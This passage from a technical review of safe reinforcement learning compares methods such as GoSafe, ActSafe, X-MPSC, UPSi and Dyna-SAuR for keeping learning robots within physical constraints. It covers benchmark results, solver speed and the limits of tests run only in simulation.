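A learner that certifies only points close to those it already knows are safe cannot cross an unsafe gap. The same limit applies to methods that search over controller settings instead of states. SafeOpt, a widely used method of this kind, starts from settings known to be safe and uses a Gaussian process to find safe settings nearby. Suppose a controller is safe with a gain between 1 and 2 or between 5 and 6, but makes the machine oscillate dangerously in between. If SafeOpt starts at 1, it will never find the second range, even if the best gain is there.

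*GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) crosses such gaps by monitoring the machine during each trial. It first searches nearby settings, as SafeOpt does. When this no longer enlarges the safe set, it also varies the starting state to learn which controllers can keep the machine safe from which states. It then tries settings far from any known safe ones. If the machine reaches the edge of the known safe states during such a trial, GoSafe switches to a controller already found to be safe from there.

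If a trial ends without an intervention, the new setting is safe for that starting state, and GoSafe can explore around it. Baumann and colleagues prove that, under suitable assumptions, the method finds the best safe setting overall while avoiding failures with high probability. They tested it on a real Furuta pendulum, an inverted pendulum mounted on a rotating arm.

GoSafe can jump between controllers, for example from a gain of 2 to a gain of 5. But during every trial the machine has to stay in states from which a backup controller can rescue it, so GoSafe could not drive a cart through a danger zone to reach safe track beyond it.

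### Growth when the dynamics are random

If actions have random effects, a learner that plans a safe route can still end up off it. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) extends the requirement that the learner have a way back to this case. It assumes that the learner knows the probability of each transition but not which states are dangerous.

The explored region can grow to include a state only if the state meets three conditions. First, a pessimistic estimate of its danger, computed from a Gaussian process and a Lipschitz constant, must be acceptable. Second, the learner must be able to return from the state to the current safe set. Third, the learner must be able to reach the state by a route on which no unintended transition leads to a state that fails either of the first two conditions.

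To pass the return test, a state must have an action with a positive chance of bringing the learner closer to the safe set and no chance of taking it outside the states still under consideration. The method removes states that fail and repeats the test, because removing one state can disqualify others. Suppose a rover at state A gets home with probability 0.9 and slides into a pit with probability 0.1. The pit breaks no constraint, but it fails the test because no action leads out of it. A passes while the pit is still under consideration and fails once the pit is removed. From any state that passes every round, the rover keeps getting chances to move closer to the safe set, so in a finite state space it eventually returns with probability one.

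Shinde and colleagues compared the method with an earlier goal-directed algorithm that ignores randomness. In a grid task, a robot crossed terrain with unsafe regions and moved in the intended direction only 35 per cent of the time. In another task, a robot arm had to push past containers of unknown weight without tipping any too far.

| Simulated task | Method | Reached the goal | Broke the constraint |
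|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 80 runs | Ignores randomness | 35% | 65% |
| Grid, 80 runs | Safe Stochastic Explorer | 100% | 0% |
| Continuous terrain, 425 runs | Ignores randomness | 41.8% | 49.8% |
| Continuous terrain, 425 runs | Safe Stochastic Explorer | 70.4% | 6.8% |
| Continuous terrain, 425 runs | The same, with caution relaxed when stuck | 88.5% | 9.9% |
| Containers, 55 runs | Ignores randomness | 36.4% | 50.9% |
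| Containers, 55 runs | Safe Stochastic Explorer, less assumed noise | 81.8% | 3.6% |
| Containers, 55 runs | Safe Stochastic Explorer, more assumed noise | 76.4% | 0% |

The continuous version drops the return test because the sets become too hard to compute. About 23 per cent of its runs on the terrain kept to the constraint but did not reach the goal. Less caution helps, so whenever the learner finds nothing new to explore, it lowers the multiplier β on its uncertainty by 1 per cent, down to a minimum of 1.45. At that value, a state that only just passes has about a 7 per cent chance of being unsafe, if the Gaussian process is correct. Shinde and colleagues attribute most of the remaining failures to poorly chosen settings for the Gaussian process.

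### Exploring where the model is uncertain

A learner that only pursues reward may never collect the data that would enlarge its safe set. If the reward has a small peak inside the set and a higher one outside, the learner can settle on the small peak without sampling near the boundary. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024; published at ICLR 2025) therefore separates exploration from the pursuit of reward.

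ActSafe keeps a safe set of policies instead of states. A policy counts as safe if its expected total cost per episode stays within a budget d. This is the weaker, average kind of safety, so single runs may exceed the budget. The learner starts with at least one safe policy and keeps a set of dynamics models that are consistent with its data. For each policy π', it computes P(π'), the highest expected cost under any of these models. It adds a new policy π if a policy π' in the set satisfies

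P(π') + D(π, π') ≤ d,

where D limits how much the costs of the two policies can differ. This is the margin calculation from the start of the section, applied to policies.

During the exploration phase, ActSafe selects the safe policy whose predicted path passes through the states where the model is most uncertain. It assesses safety pessimistically but plans for information optimistically, using whichever plausible model gives the most uncertainty along the path. After a fixed number of episodes, it stops exploring and maximises the reward within the safe set.

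#### The finite-time guarantee

As and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every episode's policy stays within the budget. After n episodes, the learner can also find a policy whose return is within ε of the best in a *reachable set*. This set contains the policies that H rounds of growth would add if the learner knew the expected costs to within ε. The number of episodes must satisfy

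n / (g β⁴) ≥ C (H + 1) T⁶ / ε².

T is the length of an episode, β scales the model's error bounds, and C collects the remaining constants. The factor g is the most information that n episodes can provide about the dynamics. If the dynamics are smooth, g grows slowly enough that a finite n satisfies the condition. Since g and β do not fall as n grows, doubling the episode length requires at least 64 times as many episodes.

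The reachable set can also be small, because D is very conservative. It multiplies differences between actions by the square of the episode length and divides them by the standard deviation of the noise. With episodes of 100 steps, a maximum cost of 1 per step, a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and dynamics with a Lipschitz constant of 1, D is about 100 for two policies whose actions always differ by 0.001. That is as large as the highest cost an episode can have. The theorem's safe set would therefore grow in very small steps, which would be smallest on the systems with the least noise.

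#### The practical version

The implemented program drops D and accepts any policy whose cost stays within the budget under every plausible model. This is still safe if the true dynamics are among the models, and it allows much larger steps. With a Gaussian process, ActSafe incurred no cost in ten episodes of exploration on simulated pendulum and cart-pole tasks. A version that used only the average prediction incurred costs, as did an exploration method without safety constraints. However, ActSafe finished with a lower reward than either of them on the pendulum swing-up task.

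For tasks with camera images, As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks. The plausible models are then only the members of the ensemble, which can all underestimate the same danger. ActSafe shares this weakness with X-MPSC. These runs also began with 200,000 steps in which the learner gathered data without any penalty for unsafe behaviour. As and colleagues compare this phase to initial training under supervision, but it means the runs do not show safe learning from the first step.

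After this warm-up, ActSafe exceeded the cost budget much less than the rival methods on the standard navigation tasks, but earned slightly less reward than the best of them. On three navigation tasks that gave a reward only at the goal, ActSafe did substantially better than a version that pursued the reward from the start, and violated the constraint only once. The need for a separate exploration objective is clearest in these tasks, because a learner that has never reached the goal has no reward to guide it.

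### What does confinement cost in reward?

In the ActSafe paper, As and colleagues argue that safety filters can lead to arbitrarily bad exploration and therefore cannot guarantee an optimal policy. A year later, Oh and colleagues published a theorem that gives such a guarantee. Both can be right, because the theorem applies to a filter for which the whole safe set is already known, whereas ActSafe has to learn what is safe.

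Let A(s) be the set of actions that are certain to keep the system in the safe set from state s. Oh and colleagues call a filter φ *perfect* if it meets two conditions in every safe state:

- It always outputs an action from A(s).
- If the learner proposes an action from A(s), the filter does not change it.

A learner behind the filter looks for the proposal a that maximises

r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(s')],

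where r is the reward, V is the value of the next state s', and φ(s, a) determines that state. As a runs over all possible proposals, φ(s, a) runs over exactly the actions in A(s). The maximum is therefore the same as for a learner that chooses directly among the safe actions. Both problems have the same equation for the optimal value, and discounting ensures that it has only one solution. The learner need not even know that the filter exists.

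#### Why a small terminal set falls outside the theorem

A predictive safety filter with a small terminal set fails the second condition. For example, if the cart is at (0, 2), with a horizon of 3 and a terminal set of states at rest, a full push leads to (2, 3). The cart can still stop at position 8 from there, but stopping takes three more steps and the plan has only two left, so the filter changes the push even though it is safe.

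The proof still works with the smaller set of permitted actions, as long as the filter always gives the same output for the same state and proposed action. It then shows that the learner can approach the best policy the filter permits, which may be much worse than the best safe policy. The cart's speed limit on the 50-unit track is an example. More training cannot lift such a limit, but a larger terminal set or a longer horizon can.

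Enlarging the terminal set during training also violates an assumption made by Oh and colleagues, that the filter does not change over time. They assume this because standard convergence proofs require a fixed environment. When a terminal set grows or a model is retrained, the same proposed action can have a different effect from one epoch to the next. Their theorem therefore applies only once the filter has stopped changing, and its full conclusion holds only if the filter is perfect by then.

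#### A small terminal set with a long horizon

Oh and colleagues tested the idea with imperfect filters on a simulated two-wheeled robot. One filter simulated each proposed action, followed by up to 100 steps of a learned fallback policy, and accepted the action if the robot slowed almost to a stop without colliding. Its terminal set was therefore about as small as the cart's, but its horizon was far longer. In two tasks, with five random seeds each, the robot never broke a constraint while it learned the task. Its final reward matched unfiltered learning on one task and exceeded it on the other, where the robot had to circle quickly inside a square wall.

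A second filter used a learned safety value instead of simulating the outcome. It allowed some violations, but fewer than unfiltered learning, and the final reward was about the same. These results suggest that an imperfect filter can be good enough, at least on these two tasks.

However, the simulating filter had an exact model of the robot, so its predictions did not become less certain over the 100 steps it looked ahead. The fallback policy had also trained in the simulator for two million steps before Oh and colleagues began counting violations, which they did over 100,000 to 150,000 steps. An agent training on a real machine would have to learn both the model and the fallback policy without crashing.

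## How well do these methods work, and on what systems?

X-MPSC needs only 8,000 recorded steps from a simple controller to start, and its basic version uses no prior model of the machine. Gronauer and colleagues tested it in 2024 on four simulated tasks. Each episode ended when a constraint was violated, so the violation counts are the number of failed episodes and don't measure how far the system went past a limit.

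| Task | State variables | Actions | Goal | Main constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 1 | Swing up from hanging | Stay out of a 30-degree range that begins 15 degrees past upright |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 1 | Balance the pole at the centre of the rail | Keep the pole within 12 degrees of upright and the cart within 2.4 of the centre |
| Two-link arm | 8 | 2 | Move the tip to a target | Keep both coordinates of the tip within 0.5 |
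| Drone | 12 | 4 | Take off and fly to a height of 1 metre | Limit the tilt of the body |

The number of state variables is a poor predictor of how much exploration a task requires. The drone has the most state variables, but its initial controller already flies it from the ground to the target, so the learner only has to improve on that flight. The arm's initial controller keeps the tip within 0.15 of the base, so the learner has to discover most of the workspace.

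The difficulty of collecting data safely also depends on the starting state. A hanging pendulum is stable, and its motor is so weak that random actions never lift it above the horizontal, so the learner can collect its first data without a backup controller. The cart-pole starts with the pole upright, where every small error grows unless the controller corrects it. Gronauer and colleagues consider collecting data around such unstable states an unsolved problem.

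### X-MPSC against methods that limit the average

Gronauer and colleagues compared X-MPSC with five other algorithms:

- Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) approximates the cost constraint near the current policy and searches for a better policy within it.
- Lag-TRPO adds a penalty for violations to the reward and adjusts its weight during training.
- Lyapunov barrier policy optimisation (LBPO) uses a Lyapunov function to restrict policy updates.
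- Safety layer (SL) corrects each action using a linear model of the cost.
- SQRL rejects actions to which a learned critic assigns too much risk.

Each experiment used five random seeds, and the reported results for every algorithm use the best settings from a coarse grid search. CPO, Lag-TRPO and LBPO had a cost limit of zero, which was meant to produce policies that never break a constraint by the end of training, but not necessarily during it.

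Even without a physics model, X-MPSC had far fewer violations than most of the other methods. SL matched it only on the drone, and SQRL usually had the second-fewest violations. Lag-TRPO earned the most reward. X-MPSC's reward was close to that of the best other methods on the cart-pole and the drone, but it fell further behind Lag-TRPO's on the pendulum and the arm.

Part of the difference in violations probably comes from the starting conditions. X-MPSC trains its first policy and its model on data from a safe controller. SL and SQRL also received initial data, which deliberately included violations, but Gronauer and colleagues describe no initial data for the other three algorithms. A policy that starts from random weights will drop the pole in most of its early episodes, and each of those failures counts as a violation. Starting every algorithm from the same safe controller would show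 more clearly how many violations the filter itself prevents.

#### What the physics model added

Gronauer and colleagues then added a physics model whose parameters were off by 20 per cent. Violations fell by roughly a factor of ten, to zero on the pendulum and almost zero on the drone. Reward rose slightly on the drone and the arm, and substantially on the pendulum, presumably because more accurate predictions let the filter accept more of the learner's actions.

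A rough physics model appears to be the most effective single addition to the method, but the simulated errors were easy to correct. The model had the right equations and only the parameter values were wrong, so the networks had to learn only a smooth correction. A real machine may also have loose joints, delays or friction that the equations leave out. The rival algorithms received no physics model, so the tenfold improvement shows the value of the extra knowledge rather than an advantage of X-MPSC over them.

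#### An untuned feedback law

X-MPSC may also be able to perform better than it did in this comparison. The feedback matrix K is meant to pull the system back towards its planned path, but Gronauer and colleagues set every entry to 0.5 on all four tasks. They expect tuning K for each task to reduce violations, but did not test this.

The cart from the earlier examples shows how much the choice of feedback can matter. With the paper's formula as printed, the cart adds half its position error and half its speed error to each planned push. If it is 1 unit ahead of the plan and 1 unit too fast, it pushes forward by 1 more than planned, and one step later it is 2 units ahead and 2 units too fast. This feedback doubles the error, whereas the feedback used earlier for the cart's tube removed it in two steps. The paper's four systems have different dynamics, so K may do less harm there. Where it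 amplifies errors, the predicted tubes become too wide and the filter rejects good plans.

Gronauer and colleagues attribute steps without a plan to wide tubes and disagreement between the networks. The rate of these failures is usually at most 2 per cent, but it reaches about 39 per cent in the arm's worst case. The difference matters because X-MPSC drops its hard constraints after N failures in a row. If N is 4, one of the two horizons they tried on the arm, and failures are independent, four given steps in a row all fail about once in six million cases at a 2 per cent failure rate, compared with about once in 43 at 39 per cent. Real failures tend to cluster, so long runs of them are even more common.

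### UPSi against X-MPSC

In 2026, Frauenknecht and colleagues compared UPSi with X-MPSC on the pendulum, the cart-pole and the drone, using eight seeds for each algorithm. They left out the arm, where X-MPSC's solver had done worst. Both filters worked with the same learning algorithm, model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), which trains a policy on short trajectories from an ensemble. They also included soft actor-critic, which learns without a model, and MBPO without a filter.

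UPSi earned about as much reward as each of the three alternatives and had fewer constraint violations than X-MPSC. The reduction in violations was larger on the cart-pole and the drone than on the pendulum. The table also lists the share of actions that each filter changed in evaluation runs and the average time it took to solve one planning problem. Each range runs from the lowest result across seeds to the highest.

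| Task | Filter | Training steps without a plan | Actions changed | Solver time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | UPSi | 0.04% | 11–52% | 0.04–0.10 s |
| Pendulum | X-MPSC | 0.56% | 0–50% | 0.25–0.96 s |
| Cart-pole | UPSi | 0.75% | 46–96% | 0.27–1.7 s |
| Cart-pole | X-MPSC | 7.15% | 0–80% | 0.41–9.1 s |
| Drone | UPSi | 0.42% | 81–100% | 10–26 s |
| Drone | X-MPSC | 0.65% | 0–39% | 4.7–37 s |

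UPSi thus intervened more often and also found a plan more often. Frequent intervention does not necessarily reduce performance, because the filter makes the smallest change that works, and it did not reduce UPSi's reward. But it does mean that the policy is not known to be safe without the filter. On the drone, UPSi changed at least four out of five actions, so removing the filter after training to save computing time would be hard to justify.

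#### Is the comparison fair?

Frauenknecht and colleagues chose UPSi's settings by grid search on these tasks, but they ran X-MPSC with the settings that had worked best in its own paper, on different versions of the tasks. In the 2024 version, the pendulum's forbidden range began 15 degrees past upright, so a pendulum that arrived too fast would enter it. In the 2026 version, the range was centred on the horizontal and began almost 80 degrees past upright. The pole could now lean 24 degrees instead of 12, but the cart had to travel 1 metre to a goal instead of staying at the centre. The drone now started half a metre up, with 65,536 initial samples instead of 8,000. A new grid search might have helped X-MPSC on all three tasks.

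The shares of steps without a plan may not be quite comparable either, and some of the gap could come from how each program defines a failure. UPSi's solver is always allowed to break constraints slightly, so it can return a plan where X-MPSC's stricter solver would report failure.

Neither objection explains why UPSi broke fewer constraints in the simulator, since those counts don't depend on what a solver reports. It is still unclear how much of the improvement comes from UPSi's certainty constraint and how much from tuning. The simplest test would be to run UPSi without that constraint and with everything else unchanged.

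### Can the solver keep up with the machine?

At 50 control steps per second, a machine needs a new action every 20 milliseconds. Gronauer and colleagues measured how long X-MPSC takes to solve one planning problem for the pendulum, using five networks with 20 neurons per layer on one core of a 2.2 GHz processor. The table's last column shows how long the resulting plan would last at 50 steps per second.

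| Horizon N | Time to find a plan | Duration of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.12 s | 0.06 s |
| 5 | 0.68 s | 0.10 s |
| 8 | 5.0 s | 0.16 s |
| 10 | 7.9 s | 0.20 s |
| 12 | 14.9 s | 0.24 s |

In a simulation, slow planning only prolongs training, because the simulated pendulum stands still while the solver works. A real pendulum keeps moving, and although it could follow its last plan while the solver prepares the next one, in every row of the table that plan ends before the next one is ready. The backup controller would then have to take over. With N = 12, the backup controller would be in control more than 98 per cent of the time, and the learner would collect hardly any new data.

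A designer could instead slow the control loop to about eight steps per second, a rate X-MPSC could reach with N = 3. But the filter can't correct errors between steps, so on the cart-pole, the pole would have more time to fall before the next correction.

#### Why the time grows so fast

In theory, the solver's time grows with the cube of the horizon N and with the cube of the combined number of state variables, actions and constraints. Solving with N = 12 should therefore take 64 times as long as with N = 3, but in the measurements it took 124 times as long.

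The networks add to the computation time because the solver evaluates them repeatedly. With N = 5, the solver took about 0.6 seconds with networks of 20 neurons per layer and 26 seconds with networks of 100. Gronauer and colleagues therefore used at most 20 neurons in the dynamics model, although their policy networks had 100, and this limits how complicated a machine the model can represent. Using a single network instead of five cut the time to 89 milliseconds, but that is still more than four times too slow, and it loses the protection of a larger ensemble.

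The terminal set also adds to the solver's work, because each face of its convex hull is another constraint. In two dimensions, a hull has no more edges than corners, but in 12 dimensions the number of faces can grow with the sixth power of the number of corners. This is why X-MPSC builds its hull over only two state variables, even on the drone.

These times could be shorter. The solver started every problem from scratch instead of from the previous plan, which is usually a good first guess, and the processor was not fast. UPSi, which uses a different solver and predicts one tube instead of five, solved the same pendulum benchmark several times faster than X-MPSC.

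#### Where UPSi would be fast enough

UPSi computed between 10 and 25 plans per second on the pendulum, so each plan took at most 0.1 seconds on average. Each plan covered 10 steps, or 0.2 seconds at 50 steps per second. A real pendulum could therefore follow one plan while the solver computed the next. However, individual plans can take longer than average to compute, and the plans in the practical version contain no feedback to correct deviations in the meantime.

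On the cart-pole, a 15-step plan would last 0.3 seconds. Computing each plan took 0.27 seconds with the fastest seed and 1.7 seconds with the slowest, so only the fastest runs would finish planning within that time.

On the drone, UPSi needed 10 to 26 seconds to find a plan that covers 0.18 seconds of flight. That is 500 to 1,300 times too slow to replan at every step, at 50 steps per second. Even in simulation, a single solver would take 12 to 31 days to filter the 102,400 steps of a training run. Frauenknecht and colleagues ran up to 12 processes in parallel and name slow solving as one of the main limitations of their work.

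### Dyna-SAuR: learning the filter as well

A filter can avoid this delay by doing the difficult calculation in advance. In Dyna-SAuR (Dyna-style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning), Eisele and colleagues train a neural network to act as the filter. The network identifies which actions are safe in each state. The machine then carries out the safe action closest to the learner's proposal, without searching for a plan.

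The network describes the safe actions with one linear condition,

w·a ≥ b,

where a is the action, w a direction and b an offset. If the effect of an action on the system is linear, as it is for many robots over a short time, a boundary of this form can separate safe actions from unsafe ones. The description can still be too strict. A car heading straight for a pillar may be able to pass it on either side, but a single condition has to rule out one of them.

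#### How one vector encodes the condition

An earlier method trained a network to output w and b directly. Many outputs then describe the same condition, since doubling both changes nothing, and others describe conditions that no available action meets or that every action meets. Eisele and colleagues let the network output a vector u with a length between 0 and 1 instead, and calculate

w = u/‖u‖ and b = (2‖u‖ − 1)‖w‖₁,

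where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of w's entries. The direction of u determines which actions are preferred, and its length determines how strict the filter is. They prove that each vector u corresponds to exactly one boundary that crosses the available range of actions.

The cart has only one action, so u is a number between −1 and 1, and b is 2|u| − 1. A perfect filter would give these outputs:

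| State (p, v) | Safe pushes | Output u |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 3) | Up to 0.25 | −0.375 |
| (5, 2) | Up to 0 | −0.5 |
| (0, 4) | Only −1 | −1 |

At (5, 2), for instance, w is −1 and b is 0, so the condition is −a ≥ 0. If the learner proposes a full push, the filter changes it to coasting.

#### How the filter learns

Training proceeds in rounds. Each round has three steps:

1. Fit an ensemble to all the data recorded so far.
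2. Train the filter on trajectories that the ensemble generates.
3. Train the control policy behind the filter, both in the model and on the actual system, and record what happens on the system.

During the second step, the filter earns 1 point for every step on which the simulated system stays both safe and within the region where the model is certain. When it leaves that region, the trajectory ends with a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. If this happens after T steps that earned a point, the total discounted score is

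Q = (1 − 2γ^T)/(1 − γ).

The score therefore measures how long the filter can keep the system safe. With γ = 0.99, a score of −100 means the system fails at once, 0 means it lasts about 69 steps, and 100 means it never fails. A filter trained only for this score would forbid almost everything, so Eisele and colleagues subtract a small penalty proportional to the length of u.

Learning the right condition for every state and policy would take too much data. Eisele and colleagues therefore start many simulated trajectories from states shortly before earlier failures, where the filter still needs training, and from states on high-reward trajectories, where too strict a filter would hurt performance most. The proposed actions come partly from the latest control policy and partly from random noise.

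Dyna-SAuR trains its filter from scratch in every round, so unlike X-MPSC, it carries no old safety labels forward, and a corrected model can remove states that an earlier filter wrongly treated as safe. But a new filter doesn't have to pass a safety test before it is used. Training ends when the average length of the simulated trajectories stops improving, even if some of them still end in failure. The filter also has no terminal set or stored plan to fall back on if it makes a mistake.

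#### Results on the cart-pole and a walking robot

Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR on two simulated systems with ten seeds each. One was a cart-pole that had to reach a distant goal. The other was Walker, a two-legged robot with 17 state variables and six actions, which had to walk as fast as possible while keeping its torso's position and angle within limits.

They compared it with three methods:

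- PPO-Lagrangian penalises violations and adjusts the penalty during training.
- DH-RL, the earlier method with direct outputs for w and b, learns its filter by interacting with the system.
- Infoprop-Dyna learns with the same kind of model as Dyna-SAuR but ignores safety.

Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than any method it was compared with, and at most one failure on the cart-pole. On the cart-pole, it earned the most reward of the three methods that consider safety, and on Walker it earned about as much as PPO-Lagrangian. Infoprop-Dyna, which does not consider safety, earned more than all three on both tasks, so Dyna-SAuR's filter reduced its reward.

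The starting conditions in this comparison were more even than in the X-MPSC benchmark. Eisele and colleagues gave Infoprop-Dyna the same initial data as Dyna-SAuR, and let PPO-Lagrangian and DH-RL train for an equal number of steps before counting failures. However, none of these three other methods uses a model to prevent failures from the first step. A 100-fold improvement over them does not show that Dyna-SAuR is safer than UPSi, which comes from the same institute but was not included in the comparison.

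In further tests on the cart-pole, the method never learned a reliable filter when it output w and b directly. Removing the penalty on the length of u left the filter good at preventing failures, but the policy earned less reward. Removing the special starting states increased failures and slightly reduced the reward.

On Walker, the safe region grew less than on the cart-pole, and the reward stopped improving. Eisele and colleagues conclude that the method is limited in how efficiently it can enlarge the certain region in many dimensions. The learned filter avoids the planner's growing computing time, but the learner still has to find informative data slightly beyond what it has learned, and in 17 dimensions it has many more directions to search.

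### Safe sets for robots that see only images

All the filters described so far take the state as a short list of numbers. A robot with a camera receives thousands of pixel values instead. A convex hull of images would be useless, because averaging two pictures of a cart in different positions gives a picture of two faint carts.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Safe Sets* (Thananjeyan, 2022) presents Latent Space Safe Sets (LS3), a method for such robots. LS3 learns to compress images into a *latent space*, where a short list of numbers represents each image. It then estimates the safe set, reward and constraints in this space, and plans there with a learned model.

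Its safe set, like the sampled safe set of Rosolia and Borrelli, contains states from which the robot has already completed the task. The robot may explore outside the set as long as it can still return, though Thananjeyan requires this only approximately. The thesis proves strong guarantees for this class of algorithms when the dynamics are random but known, so the guarantees do not cover a robot that learns its dynamics from images.

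The compression adds a source of error that the other filters don't have. A still picture of the cart at position 7 looks the same at speed 2, from which it can stop, and at speed 3, from which it can't. If the latent space contains no information about speed, no safe set in it can separate the two states, however much data the robot collects. A sequence of pictures would show the speed, but the robot still has to learn from examples which details to keep, and a detail that barely changes the picture may determine whether a plan is safe. ActSafe's experiments with camera images have the same problem.

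### Trials on real machines

Thananjeyan tested LS3 in simulation and on a physical robot. SAVED, an earlier method in the thesis, also uses a safe set built from successful runs, and its physical trials included following a figure-eight and tying a knot. These trials show that a robot can use such a set outside a simulator, on tasks that would be hard to describe with equations. The trials started with a robot that had already succeeded at the task, which is a stronger starting point than X-MPSC's controller that only keeps a machine still.

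Predictive safety filters have also worked on hardware. Frauenknecht and colleagues cite *Safety Filtering While Training*, published by Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig in 2025, as a real-world success, but its filter relies on an engineering model of the machine, so it was not exposed to the errors of a neural network that is still learning. In 2021, GoSafe learned directly on a real rotating pendulum, but it chose between controller settings rather than training a neural-network policy.

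The benchmark results for X-MPSC, UPSi and Dyna-SAuR all come from simulations. Gronauer and colleagues want to make their solver faster so that it can run on a real robot, and Frauenknecht and colleagues also leave hardware tests to future work. Of the systems they tested, the pendulum would be the natural one to try first, since UPSi is nearly fast enough for it and a hanging pendulum is safe to start from. Even then, the experimenter would lose some conveniences of the simulator, which ran eight copies of the system in parallel and reset each one undamaged after a violation.
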